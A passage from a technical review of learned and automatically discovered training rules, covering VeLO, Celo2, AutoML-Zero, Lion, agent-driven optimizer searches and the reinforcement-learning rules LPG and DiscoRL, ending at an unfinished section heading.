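VeLO's results on larger tasks were mixed. It matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six benchmark tasks much larger than those used in meta-training, and it did well on some kinds of model not used in meta-training, such as object detectors. But it began to fall behind tuned optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights. Many runs of a 100-million-weight language model diverged until the team added weight decay. Training a language model with 8 billion weights was unstable even with weight decay, and the result was worse than with an untuned Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of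 Adam, even though VeLO used batches four times as large.

VeLO also got worse as runs approached 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, it was far more effective than a tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than both the baseline and its own shorter runs.

VeLO also handled resumed training poorly. People often continue to train a finished model on new data, but every run in VeLO's meta-training had started from random weights and had a length fixed in advance. Running VeLO past the stated number of steps tended to make the model slowly diverge. Resetting its memory often made the loss jump, as did switching to VeLO after another optimizer had partly trained the model. The best remedy, keeping the memory and raising the stated number of steps, still did slightly worse than a single uninterrupted run in most comparisons.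 These failures show that VeLO's update depends on its memory and the stage of the run as well as on the current weights and gradient. An implicit bias measured early in a run might therefore not hold later in the run or in fine-tuning.

The team used VeLO to train a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward. With one reinforcement-learning algorithm, the robot learned to walk but earned much less reward than it did with Adam, and with another it learned only to stand still.

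All of these failures occurred on tasks very unlike those of meta-training, as Metz and colleagues point out.

### The dispute over VeLO's speed

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO independently in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* and disputed the main claims made for it. They used four tasks from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium: predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), classifying photographs (ImageNet) and predicting properties of molecules (OGBG). They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings, whereas the VeLO team had compared it only with Adam on this benchmark.

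Their first conclusion was that VeLO does have a setting that needs tuning, the number of steps the user supplies. They tried the number that would fill the time limit and 75% of that number. Only the shorter setting reached the target training loss in time on the advertising task, and only the longer one did on the molecule task.

Their second conclusion was that VeLO does not consistently find better solutions. These are the losses after a fixed number of steps, for VeLO and two of the five other optimizers:

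| Task | Training: Adam | Training: NAdamW | Training: VeLO | Validation: Adam | Validation: NAdamW | Validation: VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1225 | 0.1220 | 0.1229 | 0.1237 | 0.1237 | 0.1240 |
| FastMRI | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| ImageNet | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.105 | 1.94 | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| OGBG | 0.0165 | 0.0197 | 0.0153 | 0.0515 | 0.0483 | 0.0522 |

In the last two rows, VeLO's training loss is a poor guide to its validation loss. On ImageNet, its training loss was more than twice Adam's, yet its validation loss was the lowest of all six optimizers. On OGBG, it had the lowest training loss and the highest validation loss. These results don't isolate implicit bias, because the networks did not fit the training data equally well. Rezk and colleagues suggest that some of the tasks are prone to overfitting, so an optimizer that fits the training data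 less closely can do better on new data.

Their third conclusion was that VeLO is not faster at reducing the training loss. They set a target for each task and scored each optimizer, with 1 meaning that it was the fastest to the target on every task. By clock time, Adam scored 1.00 on the training targets and VeLO scored 0.19. VeLO led on the validation targets with 0.71, followed by NAdamW with 0.49 and Adam with 0.24.

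The first conclusion is correct but applies to Adam too. Rezk and colleagues ran Adam with a schedule that lowers the step size over the run. That schedule also requires knowing the run's length, which they set to 75% of the benchmark's suggested number of steps. The shorter length might have helped Adam reach the targets sooner, but VeLO scored only 0.16 on the training targets with the same setting.

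VeLO's largest speedups came from small tasks like those of its meta-training, and they did not carry over to these four larger tasks, though four are too few for a firm ranking. Rezk and colleagues argue that this undermines the case for using so much compute on meta-training, which is worthwhile only if the rule works on new problems.

### Celo2 line by line

Moudgil and colleagues took the opposite approach and reduced what the outer loop has to learn. Their first optimizer, Celo, needed only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training. It learned a step-size schedule as well as an update, and Moudgil and colleagues blame the learned schedule for its failure to carry over to large models. Celo2 has no learned schedule. At each step it does the following:

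1. It updates three running averages of the gradient and one of the squared gradient for each weight, plus averages by row and column, much as VeLO does.
2. For each tensor, it collects the inputs for every weight, including the gradient, the averages and the weight's current value. It divides each kind of input by its root mean square over the tensor, so the overall scale of the gradients doesn't matter.
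3. A network with two hidden layers of eight units turns each weight's inputs into one number. The same network serves every tensor, since there is no LSTM.
4. If the tensor is a matrix, Celo2 orthogonalizes the resulting matrix of numbers. This makes its stretch factors roughly equal, as in Muon.
5. It divides the result by its root mean square, so that every update has the same overall size.
6. It multiplies the update by a step size, subtracts it from the weights, and applies weight decay. The user chooses the step size and its schedule.

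Biases, embeddings (the tables that turn words into numbers) and other parameters outside the main weight matrices get ordinary Adam updates instead. A simpler version, Celo2-base, uses the learned network for all parameters and skips the orthogonalization.

The fourth line uses a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. It first scales the matrix down and then repeats a fixed calculation five times. Each repetition changes a stretch factor s to

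3.4445·s − 4.7750·s³ + 2.0315·s⁵

After five repetitions, stretch factors of 0.5 and 0.1, which differ fivefold, become about 0.77 and 0.71, which differ by less than 10%. This step therefore removes most of the differences in strength that the learned network gave to different directions. Because the overall size is also fixed, the network mainly determines which directions each matrix moves in.

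Meta-training used four image-classification tasks with 8×8-pixel images and tiny networks. The outer objective was the average loss over runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. VeLO uses a form of evolution strategies that updates θ only after a complete run, while Celo2 uses persistent evolution strategies and updates θ every 50 steps. Because the loss in a later stretch also depends on earlier perturbations, the persistent method multiplies that loss by the sum of all perturbations so far in the run, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

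### How Celo2 compares with AdamW and Muon

Celo2 beat AdamW on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks used in its meta-training. Moudgil and colleagues also trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training. Celo2 beat AdamW there too, and reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half as many steps. On three Atari games, it did about as well as AdamW, while VeLO stagnated at much lower scores.

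The comparison with VeLO is slightly uneven because VeLO ran in its automatic mode, while Celo2 and AdamW each used the best of several step sizes. VeLO was designed to need no tuning, a goal that Celo2 gives up.

Muon was a closer competitor. On a language model with 124 million weights, Muon's final validation loss was 3.3564 and Celo2's was 3.3679. Celo2 did better, at 3.3559, only when the researchers multiplied its updates by 0.2, a setting borrowed from a version of Muon. With this scaling, the two optimizers differ only in the matrix they orthogonalize, but the gap of 0.0005 is too small to show that Celo2's learned part is better than Muon's simple running average.

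To find out what makes Celo2 work, Moudgil and colleagues changed one part of Celo2-base at a time, repeated the meta-training where necessary, and trained a language model with 30 million weights:

| Version of Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.812 |
| No normalization of the output | 3.961 |
| Normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Learned magnitude as well as direction | 3.900 |
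| 4 hidden units per layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| 32 hidden units per layer | 3.869 |
| No task augmentation in meta-training | 4.417 |

Letting the rule learn the size of its output made it worse on this larger task, as did using a larger network. Fixing the size by hand helped, but only if meta-training also used the fixed size. In a separate test on the 124-million-weight model, adding orthogonalization and using Adam for the one-dimensional parameters each improved the results further.

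However, the largest effect in the table came from task augmentation, which randomly rescales a network's weights during meta-training. This makes the tasks more varied without fixing any part of the rule by hand, so the hand-fixed parts explain only some of Celo2's success on large models.

### Longer runs and imitation of experts

Meta-training on short runs does not prepare a rule for long ones. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, from July 2026, attributes part of this problem to wasted meta-training. If every unroll starts from random weights, the outer loop keeps training the rule on early steps, which the rule soon handles well, and rarely reaches the later steps where it fails. The paper's method, ELO, makes two changes to meta-training.

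The first is a resume buffer. After each unroll, ELO saves the training state from the point of lowest loss, because problems begin after that. The next unroll starts from the saved state with probability 0.8 and from new random weights otherwise. Used alone, the buffer made meta-training unstable because it exposed the rule to hard cases before the rule performed well enough.

The second change is early imitation. At first a hand-designed optimizer, the expert, trains the network, and the learned rule's score depends only on how closely its proposed updates match the expert's in direction and size. During meta-training, control gradually passes to the learned rule, and its score gradually comes to depend on the loss instead. Matching the direction mattered more than matching the size. Muon was the best expert for Celo2, while Adam was best for an older design that treats each weight separately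 and so can't easily reproduce Muon's matrix operations.

With both changes, meta-training took less than 7 GPU-hours. Averaged over three runs, the accuracy on ImageNet's validation images was:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

On language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower validation loss than Muon, but at 1.3 billion weights Muon's loss was lower. The researchers conclude that their learned rules still carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed optimizers do. They suspect the cause is meta-training on only four tiny tasks, but have not tested larger ones.

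### Use outside research

Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025) observe in *PyLO* that practitioners seldom use VeLO, and attribute this largely to practical obstacles. VeLO runs on JAX, while about 70% of the machine-learning community uses PyTorch. There was also no standard way to share a trained optimizer's parameters, and the extra computing time discouraged practitioners.

PyLO is a library that brings VeLO and a simpler learned optimizer to PyTorch. In an ordinary implementation, a GPU runs each small operation of the per-weight network separately and moves the intermediate results in and out of memory. PyLO combines these operations, which raised the training speed of one image classifier using VeLO from about 50 to 191 images per second. Janson and colleagues also found that adding hand-designed weight decay and step-size schedules could substantially improve the learned optimizers.

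None of these papers reports a frontier model trained with a learned optimizer. Moudgil and colleagues hope that learned optimizers will one day be used directly to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products rely. AI companies don't publish all of their training methods, so some could be using learned optimizers privately.

A more recent design, described in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026), restricts the learned part further, to reweighting past gradients. It divides the weights into groups of at most 256 and stores averages of each group's gradients over successive time spans, from the latest step to the distant past. A network with about 37,000 parameters outputs a coefficient for each average. The optimizer multiplies each average by its coefficient and adds the results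 to get the group's update.

Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with fewer than 10,000 weights each. The rule then trained a small language model for 100,000 steps and reached a validation loss of 3.46, compared with 3.81 for Adam. Adam still updated the embeddings and the output layer in the rule's run. On a second language model, the gap was 0.4%. Adam and the other baselines used default settings, so these results show that the rule works without tuning but not that it beats a well-tuned Adam.

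### What the hand-fixed parts reveal about the solutions

| | VeLO | Celo2 | Choi and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the update | Learned | Learned, then orthogonalized | Learned mixture of past gradients |
| Size of the update | Learned | Set by the user | Learned for each group |
| Change in step size over the run | Learned | Set by the user | Learned |
| Meta-training | 4,000 TPU-months | 4.5 GPU-hours | 0.87 GPU-hours |

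Fixing parts of a rule by hand can also limit its implicit bias. Celo2 gives each update a root mean square of 1 before multiplying it by the step size η. In the same step, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ. If the root mean square of a matrix's weights is r before the step, it is at most (1 − ηλ)r + η afterward, which cannot exceed 1/λ if r did not. This limit follows from the last two lines of the algorithm, so it holds for any parameters meta-training might produce. But it is loose, because the decay of 0.1 that Moudgil and colleagues often used allows a root mean square of 10, and the weights of large networks usually start far below 1.

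Celo2 and Muon both orthogonalize their updates, but the theorems showing that Muon favors a large spectral-norm margin don't apply to Celo2. Those theorems require the orthogonalized matrix to be the gradient or an average of past gradients, whereas Celo2 orthogonalizes the output of a neural network that also receives the current weights.

The rule by Choi and colleagues has a tighter constraint, as the two-weight regression example shows. Every gradient in that example is a multiple of (2, 1), so if both weights are in one group, every update is too. Starting from zero, the rule can then fit the data exactly only by reaching gradient descent's solution, whatever coefficients the learned network outputs. The same is true of any linear regression in which all the weights form a single group. The argument fails if the two weights are in separate groups, because each then has its own coefficients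 and the ratio between the weights can change. A large network has many thousands of groups, so the constraint is much weaker for real models.

None of the benchmark results could have revealed these constraints or shown which solutions a rule tends to reach when several are possible. One result hints at a difference in the solutions. When *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* compared optimizers on ImageNet, the learned ones tended to overfit with the amount of data augmentation (random changes to the training images) that suited AdamW. They did best with stronger augmentation, which made AdamW worse. The learned optimizers may tend to reach solutions that generalize less well, or they may just fit the training images faster. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing networks at equal training loss.

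## Searching for learning algorithms as programs

The learned part of VeLO or Celo2 is a set of network parameters, and people can learn almost nothing about what the rule does by reading them. People can read and simplify a symbolic rule, and sometimes prove theorems about it. Searches for symbolic rules differ mainly in how much the researchers supply at the start. *AutoML-Zero* supplied neither gradients nor a neural network. The search that found Lion started from AdamW, and the AI agents that searched for optimizers in 2026 mostly started from Muon.

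### How AutoML-Zero tests and changes programs

*AutoML-Zero* searched for complete learning algorithms, including the model's form, its starting weights and the update rule. Each candidate is a program with three functions that share a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices. Setup runs once and fills the memory with starting values. Predict computes an output from an example's input. Learn receives the correct label and changes the memory.

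To score a program, the computer runs Setup and then alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples. It then runs only Predict on validation examples and measures the error. The score is the median result over several tasks.

The search builds programs from a set of 65 elementary operations, such as multiplying a matrix by a vector, taking a sine or drawing a random number. The researchers chose operations that people typically learn by high school and deliberately left out derivatives, matrix decompositions and all concepts from machine learning.

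The outer loop is an evolutionary search over a population of 100 to 1,000 programs, which all start empty in the main experiments. Each cycle removes the oldest program, copies the best of ten others picked at random (tournament selection), and usually mutates the copy. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, changes one part of an instruction, or replaces all the instructions in one function with random ones.

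Good programs are extremely rare. Even for simple linear regression, with a restricted set of operations, only about one random program in ten million beat a hand-designed one. Evolution was about five times as efficient as random search on that task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. The search was feasible because the tasks were small enough for one processor core to test thousands of programs per second. For example, the researchers compressed each image to between 8 and 256 numbers.

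### The program that rediscovered backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network with several layers, applies the chain rule of calculus backward from the output. To test whether evolution could discover it, the researchers generated data with two-layer "teacher" networks with random weights. The best program, rewritten here in ordinary notation, was also a two-layer network. M is its matrix of first-layer weights, u is its list of second-layer weights, x is the input and y is the correct output.

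- **Setup** fills M and u with small random numbers and sets a step size η.
- **Predict** computes h = Mx, replaces the negative entries of h with zero to get a, and outputs p = u·a.
- **Learn** does the following:
  1. Set g to 1 for each active unit (one whose entry in h is not negative) and to 0 for the others.
  2. Compute the error, e = y − p.
  3. Compute d = η·e·g.
  4. Multiply d by u entry by entry, multiply each result by every entry of x, and add the resulting matrix to M.
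  5. Add d to u.

The change to M is exactly the gradient descent step for a squared error. It passes the error back through the second-layer weights and blocks it at inactive units, as the chain rule requires.

The evolved program's update to u only approximates gradient descent's. Gradient descent would change each second-layer weight by η·e·a, in proportion to its unit's output a. The evolved program uses g in place of a, so it changes the weights of all active units by the same amount. These changes have the correct signs, so small steps still lower the loss, but the implicit bias is different. Suppose, as in the two-weight regression example, that the first layer is fixed, its two units output 2 and 1, and the target is 5. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches the weights (2, 1), whereas the evolved rule keeps the two weights equal and reaches (5/3, 5/3), the same solution as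 sign descent.

The researchers also made the task easier by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixing the length of each function to match a known solution. When the search used a single teacher, the evolved program contained the teacher's formula and weights, so it had nothing to learn. Code that learns the weights appeared when the researchers used many teachers, for instance 100, because no fixed weights would suit them all.

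### A search with fewer restrictions

The next experiment removed the teachers and the restrictions on operations and length. Each task was to distinguish two classes of small images, such as two of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The researchers ran the search 20 times, and 13 of the resulting programs did better than a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes not used in the search.

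They then tested the best program on full-sized images. They retuned its constants first, and gave the hand-designed models as much computing power for tuning as the evolved program had received for its discovery and tuning combined. The accuracies on two-class tasks were:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
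| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

This program made two noisy copies of the input, a by adding a random vector and b by subtracting the same vector. Its output was aᵀWb, a weighted sum of the products of each entry of a with each entry of b. It updated W using the correct gradient divided by its length. To make predictions on new data, it used the sum of the weight matrices from every training step, which classifies images the same way their average would.

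Dividing by the length removes the size of the error from the update, so an example the program already classifies confidently changes W as much as one it gets badly wrong. The margin theorems for gradient descent rely on confidently classified examples gradually losing their influence, so their reasoning doesn't carry over to this rule.

### Adaptations to the tasks

The researchers also tested whether evolution would produce different algorithms for different kinds of tasks. They started from the two-layer network produced by the teacher experiment, changed one feature of the tasks, and ran 30 searches with the change and 30 without it.

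| Change to the tasks | What evolved | Searches with the change | Searches without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise added inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes over the data instead of 100 | A step size that shrinks during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| 10 classes instead of 2 | A step size computed from the average of the weights | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

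People also use noise to discourage a network from memorizing a small training set, and a shrinking step size to help when training has to be short. The outer objective measured performance on validation examples, so it could reward noise even though noise makes the training data harder to fit.

There is no known explanation for why the third adaptation helps, even though a person can read the rule in full. The adaptation makes each step depend on the current weights as well as the gradient, so it could affect which solution the network reaches.

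### Would other searches converge on gradient descent?

The teacher experiment shows that a search can assemble gradient descent from arithmetic operations. It is weak evidence that other searches would do the same, because the data came from two-layer networks and the search had only the operations needed to build such a network. *AutoML-Zero* acknowledges that such data and operations favor known algorithms.

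The image experiment is better evidence because its best program computed a correct gradient without either of these advantages. However, the case study covers only the best program from 20 runs, and the search space still reflected human choices. For instance, programs could process only one example at a time, which ruled out techniques that work on batches.

Even if every search found rules that use gradients, those rules might not share gradient descent's implicit bias. A gradient describes how the loss changes with each weight, and a rule can use this information in many ways. One of the evolved programs did not use how strongly each unit was active, and another did not use the size of the error. The outer objective rewarded good predictions on validation data, not similarity to gradient descent.

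Searches over many varied tasks will probably tend to find rules that use gradients, because gradients provide information about how to improve and take little compute to calculate. There is no similar reason to expect these rules to be biased toward the same solutions. Most later searches can't be used to test either possibility, because researchers supplied the gradients and started from existing optimizers.

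### How Chen and colleagues found Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues searched only for the update rule. Each candidate program received the weights, the gradient, the current value of a step-size schedule and two memory variables, and it could use 45 mathematical functions. The population started as copies of AdamW. This mattered because the best of more than two million random programs was still clearly worse than AdamW.

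Each search took about three days on 100 TPU chips and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Most duplicated earlier ones, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing. Several searches together took about 3,000 TPU-days. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) leaves direct symbolic search out of its experiments partly because of the compute required, since each test in reinforcement learning usually means running a demanding simulation.

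The search tasks took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. In many runs, programs kept improving on the search tasks after they had begun to get worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger. If a program beat the baseline there, they tested it again on tasks 100 times larger than the search tasks.

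The program Chen and colleagues selected contained some odd steps, including a hyperbolic cosine whose result was never used. It also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which is a roundabout way of taking the number's sign. They simplified the program by hand and removed two more operations because performance didn't drop without them. That test could have missed a change in which of several equally good solutions the rule tends to reach.

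The result was Lion. With gradient g, running average m, step size η and weight decay λ, each step is:

c = 0.9·m + 0.1·g

w ← w − η·(sign(c) + λ·w)

m ← 0.99·m + 0.01·g

Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the same distance η at each step. It stores one running average per weight where Adam stores two, so it needs less memory. It averages gradients over a long period but gives the current gradient extra influence on the update.

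### Lion's results

Lion beat AdamW on many image tasks. On one image classifier trained on ImageNet, Lion reached 77.44% accuracy, compared with 75.48% for AdamW, even though its training error was higher. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which discourages overfitting. Consistent with this, Lion's advantage shrank to 0.65 percentage points when they applied strong data augmentation, which also discourages overfitting.

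The largest language models used to compare Lion with Adafactor had 7.5 billion weights and were trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The two optimizers gave the same perplexity, a measure of loss, throughout training. But the model trained with Lion scored slightly higher on language tasks, averaging 61.7 against 61.3 on 21 tests of understanding and 24.7 against 24.1 on three tests of text generation. Models with 1.1 and 2.1 billion weights showed the same pattern. These differences are small, but they suggest a different implicit bias more strongly than the ImageNet result does, because the losses were equal.

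### What Lion's weight decay does

Chen and colleagues had no theorem about which solutions Lion tends to reach when they published it. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (Dong, Li and Lin, 2024) explains that a later analysis partly answered this question. With weight decay of strength λ, Lion minimizes the loss subject to the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in absolute value.

The limit follows from the formula, just as the limit on Celo2's weights does. When a weight reaches size 1/λ, weight decay shrinks it by η, which is the most the sign term can add.

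Dong and colleagues proved that Lion converges to a KKT point of the constrained problem, under standard assumptions about the smoothness of the loss and the noise in the gradients. At such a point, each weight either has a zero gradient or sits at the limit, where only pushing it farther out would lower the loss. They also showed that the constraint may have no effect in some runs. If the step size times λ is at most 1/(2K) for a run of K steps, and the weights start within half the limit, they stay within three-quarters of it.

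In the family of rules that Chen, Li and Liu used to analyze Muon, replacing Lion's sign function with another function changes the constraint.

The theorem describes only part of Lion's bias, as the two-weight regression example shows. If λ is 0.1, the limit is 10. Every exact fit from (−2.5, 10) to (7.5, −10) is within this limit and has a zero gradient, so all of these fits are KKT points and the theorem doesn't determine which one Lion reaches.

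The formula does favor one. The two gradient entries always have the same sign, so if the running average starts at zero, the sign term moves both weights by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. Weight decay shrinks that difference by a fraction ηλ at every step. If the steps are small, Lion therefore ends close to (5/3, 5/3) from any starting weights. Without weight decay, the result would depend on the starting weights.

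Lion shows that researchers can at least partly work out a discovered rule's bias after the fact. But its formula has only three lines and resembles sign descent, which researchers had already studied.

### Optimizers from evolution and language models

More recent searches have produced more complicated rules. Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, combined seven standard ingredients, such as the gradient, its sign and Adam's update. Evolution chose the ingredients, their proportions and settings such as the step size. After 50 generations and about 13 hours on one GPU, the best rule was

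change in w = −η·(0.73·sign(g) + 3.63·Adam's update)

The rule scored 7.7% higher than Adam on CIFAR-10. The score was mostly test accuracy, and the search had used the same score on the same three image datasets, so the comparison doesn't show how well the rule would do elsewhere. Marfinetz sees the rule's sign term as independent support for Lion's design, but that support is limited because the sign of the gradient was one of the seven ingredients supplied to the search. Marfinetz also ran only one search, with small networks, and offers no theory of the rule.

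Li and colleagues used language models to propose the candidates in OPTScientist. One agent suggests hypotheses, another turns them into programs in a restricted language, a third compiles and tests the programs, and a fourth reviews the results. The restricted language lets the compiler reject many invalid programs before they use any training time. If the search stalls, the reviewing agent can propose a small extension to the language.

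The best rule from this process, RS-MR, modifies Muon. It rescales each row of the averaged gradient matrix before orthogonalizing the matrix. It then divides the result into blocks and multiplies each block by two numbers between 0 and 1. One number is larger if the averaged gradient has recently agreed with new gradients, and the other is larger if the proposed update agrees with the current gradient. Blocks with less agreement therefore change less.

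Li and colleagues compared RS-MR with other optimizers on a language model with 1.1 billion weights, trained on 3.15 billion tokens. The validation loss, in bits per byte of text, was:

| Optimizer | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.798 |
| Muon | 0.803 |
| AdamW | 0.898 |
| Lion | 0.920 |

RS-MR was ahead of Muon at every checkpoint, and the final gap was about 0.6%. It used only 0.4% more memory for its running averages. Li and colleagues don't know why RS-MR beats Muon, and they say that broader claims would need larger models, longer runs and more datasets.

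RS-MR's implicit bias is unknown too. The theorems about Muon assume that the update's stretch factors are equal. RS-MR multiplies the blocks by different numbers, which generally makes the stretch factors unequal, so those theorems don't cover it.

### AI agents as optimizer researchers

Coding agents can also search without a special programming language, by editing an optimizer's code and running experiments. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that turns coding agents into research assistants for machine learning and mathematics. The longest session ran for more than 20 hours and started experiments on several machines without human intervention.

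A popular test for this kind of research is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights efficiently. In one version, the model and data are fixed, and contestants try to reach a target validation loss in as few steps as possible by changing the optimizer, its settings and the starting weights. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes giving this task to two agents, Claude Code and Codex. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks, and the better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

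The agents succeeded mainly by combining and tuning published methods, including several variants of Muon. When the instructions required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment that removed internet access. The company ran 18 models 153 times in total, starting from a version of Muon that needed 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Almost all the models found the same successful ideas, which resembled existing methods. The better models differed mostly in testing ideas more carefully, and they often removed components that had stopped helping.

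In one run, the model Kimi K3 tried to improve Muon's orthogonalization. The usual formula, which Celo2 also uses, turns a stretch factor of 1 into about 0.70. Kimi K3 found coefficients that keep it almost exactly at 1, but training was worse with them. Muon's success may not depend on accurate orthogonalization, though a single run is weak evidence.

The models' ideas may be similar because all the runs started from Muon and the models had probably learned about many of the same methods from their training data, rather than because searches by AI agents naturally converge. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) found that the starting point matters in language-model searches on five problems in other areas, such as packing circles into a square. The variety of candidates tended to fall as a search went on, and the quality of the early candidates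 predicted the final result. If optimizer searches behave the same way, separate searches from Muon could agree without having found the only good answer.

Several of the winning changes limit the size of weights or updates, or average the weights near the end of training. Any of these could alter a rule's implicit bias, meaning which solutions it tends to reach. The contest would not detect most such effects, because it counts only the steps needed to reach one validation loss. Prime Intellect also doubts that methods developed in this way would necessarily work at larger scale.

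### Which discovered rules reached large-scale training

Of the rules in this section, Lion has the best-documented large-scale use. Chen and colleagues report that Google has used it in production to train the model that predicts clicks on search ads. They also report cases where Lion's advantage over AdamW is small or not statistically significant, including on some large language datasets and when training with small batches. Li and colleagues found that Lion did worse than AdamW on their language model.

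The published tests of the rules from 2025 and 2026 are much smaller. RS-MR's main test used a model with 1.1 billion weights, the agents' optimizers were tested on models with 124 million, and Marfinetz used small image classifiers. Gains at this scale may not last. Ranganath notes that the reported advantages of new optimizers can shrink when researchers tune the baseline equally well or train larger models.

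People designed Muon, the most widely adopted new optimizer for large language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon or a variant of it.

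## Learned rules for reinforcement learning

VeLO, Lion and RS-MR all take the gradient of a human-written loss and determine how it changes the weights. In reinforcement learning, choosing the loss is itself a large part of the problem. An agent observes a situation, acts and receives rewards, often long after the actions that led to them, and nobody tells it which action was correct. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less.

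A reinforcement-learning rule determines what the agent predicts and which targets its policy and predictions move toward. Most hand-designed rules have the agent predict values, which are expected future returns. Suppose an agent predicts a value of 4, takes an action, receives a reward of 1, and then predicts a value of 5 for the next situation. Ignoring discounting, a standard rule sets the target for the first prediction to 1 + 5 = 6 and makes the action more likely because the result was better than predicted. Using a later prediction to set the target for an earlier one is called bootstrapping.

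LPG and DiscoRL are learned rules that choose the targets an agent is trained toward and leave the weight changes to an ordinary optimizer. Learned optimizers instead replace the later step, which turns the gradient into a weight change.

### LPG and its toy worlds

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the first rule in which both what the agent predicts and how it uses the predictions are learned. Each agent outputs a policy and 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. An LSTM processes a stretch of the agent's experience backward. For each step, it outputs a number that raises or lowers the probability of the chosen action, and a target for the 30 numbers.

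LPG was meta-trained on 15 toy environments, mostly small grid worlds. The 30 numbers came to resemble values. A small network could recover the true values from them almost as well as from conventional value estimates. It could also recover values over shorter horizons, which a single conventional estimate doesn't contain. LPG exceeded human scores on 14 Atari games without training on anything similar, but it did worse on Atari overall than A2C, a standard hand-designed rule.

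Conventional value learning provably converges when the agent stores its predictions in a table. LPG has no such guarantee. Its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge, but in tests, predictions from two random starting points ended up almost the same. The LPG paper warns that a rule learned from data may capture unintended bias in its training environments.

### How DiscoRL updates an agent

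DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*, develops the same idea on a much larger scale. The agent outputs its policy π, a list of numbers y for the current situation, and a list z for each available action. Nobody assigns a meaning to y or z. The agent also makes two predictions with preset meanings, the value of each action and the policy at the next step, so that the search can concentrate on finding something new. One update goes as follows:

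1. The agent acts in its environment and stores the experience.
2. A neural network called the meta-network takes in the actions, the rewards and the agent's own outputs over a stretch of that experience. It produces a target for each output: π̂, ŷ and ẑ. It does not receive the observations themselves, so the same rule can train agents that see very different things.
3. The loss measures how far the outputs are from their targets:

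   loss = average of [ KL(π̂, π) + KL(ŷ, y) + KL(ẑ, z) ] + loss for the two preset predictions

4. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this loss, and a hand-designed optimizer changes the agent's weights.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. If the policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 each and the target is (0.8, 0.2), the gradient with respect to the two actions' scores is (−0.3, 0.3). Gradient descent therefore raises the first score and lowers the second.

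The agent's weights still change by ordinary gradient-based training, so any implicit bias in the optimizer remains. The meta-network adds a second source of bias because it sets the targets. It also keeps a memory across updates throughout the agent's training, so the same experience can lead to different targets at different times.

### How the outer loop trained the rule

The outer objective is the agents' return. In the notation used for learned optimizers, with θ for the rule's parameters and w for the agent's weights, the outer gradient has two factors:

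effect of θ on return = (effect of θ on w) × (effect of w on return)

Oh and colleagues computed the first factor by backpropagating through 20 consecutive agent updates. They estimated the second with a conventional actor-critic method, so a hand-designed reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the learned one. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, shared the meta-network and contributed to its gradient.

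An agent's training involves far more than 20 updates, so the outer gradient directly reflects only the rule's fairly quick effects on return. VeLO's meta-training scored complete runs, so it selected more strongly for long-run outcomes.

### DiscoRL's results

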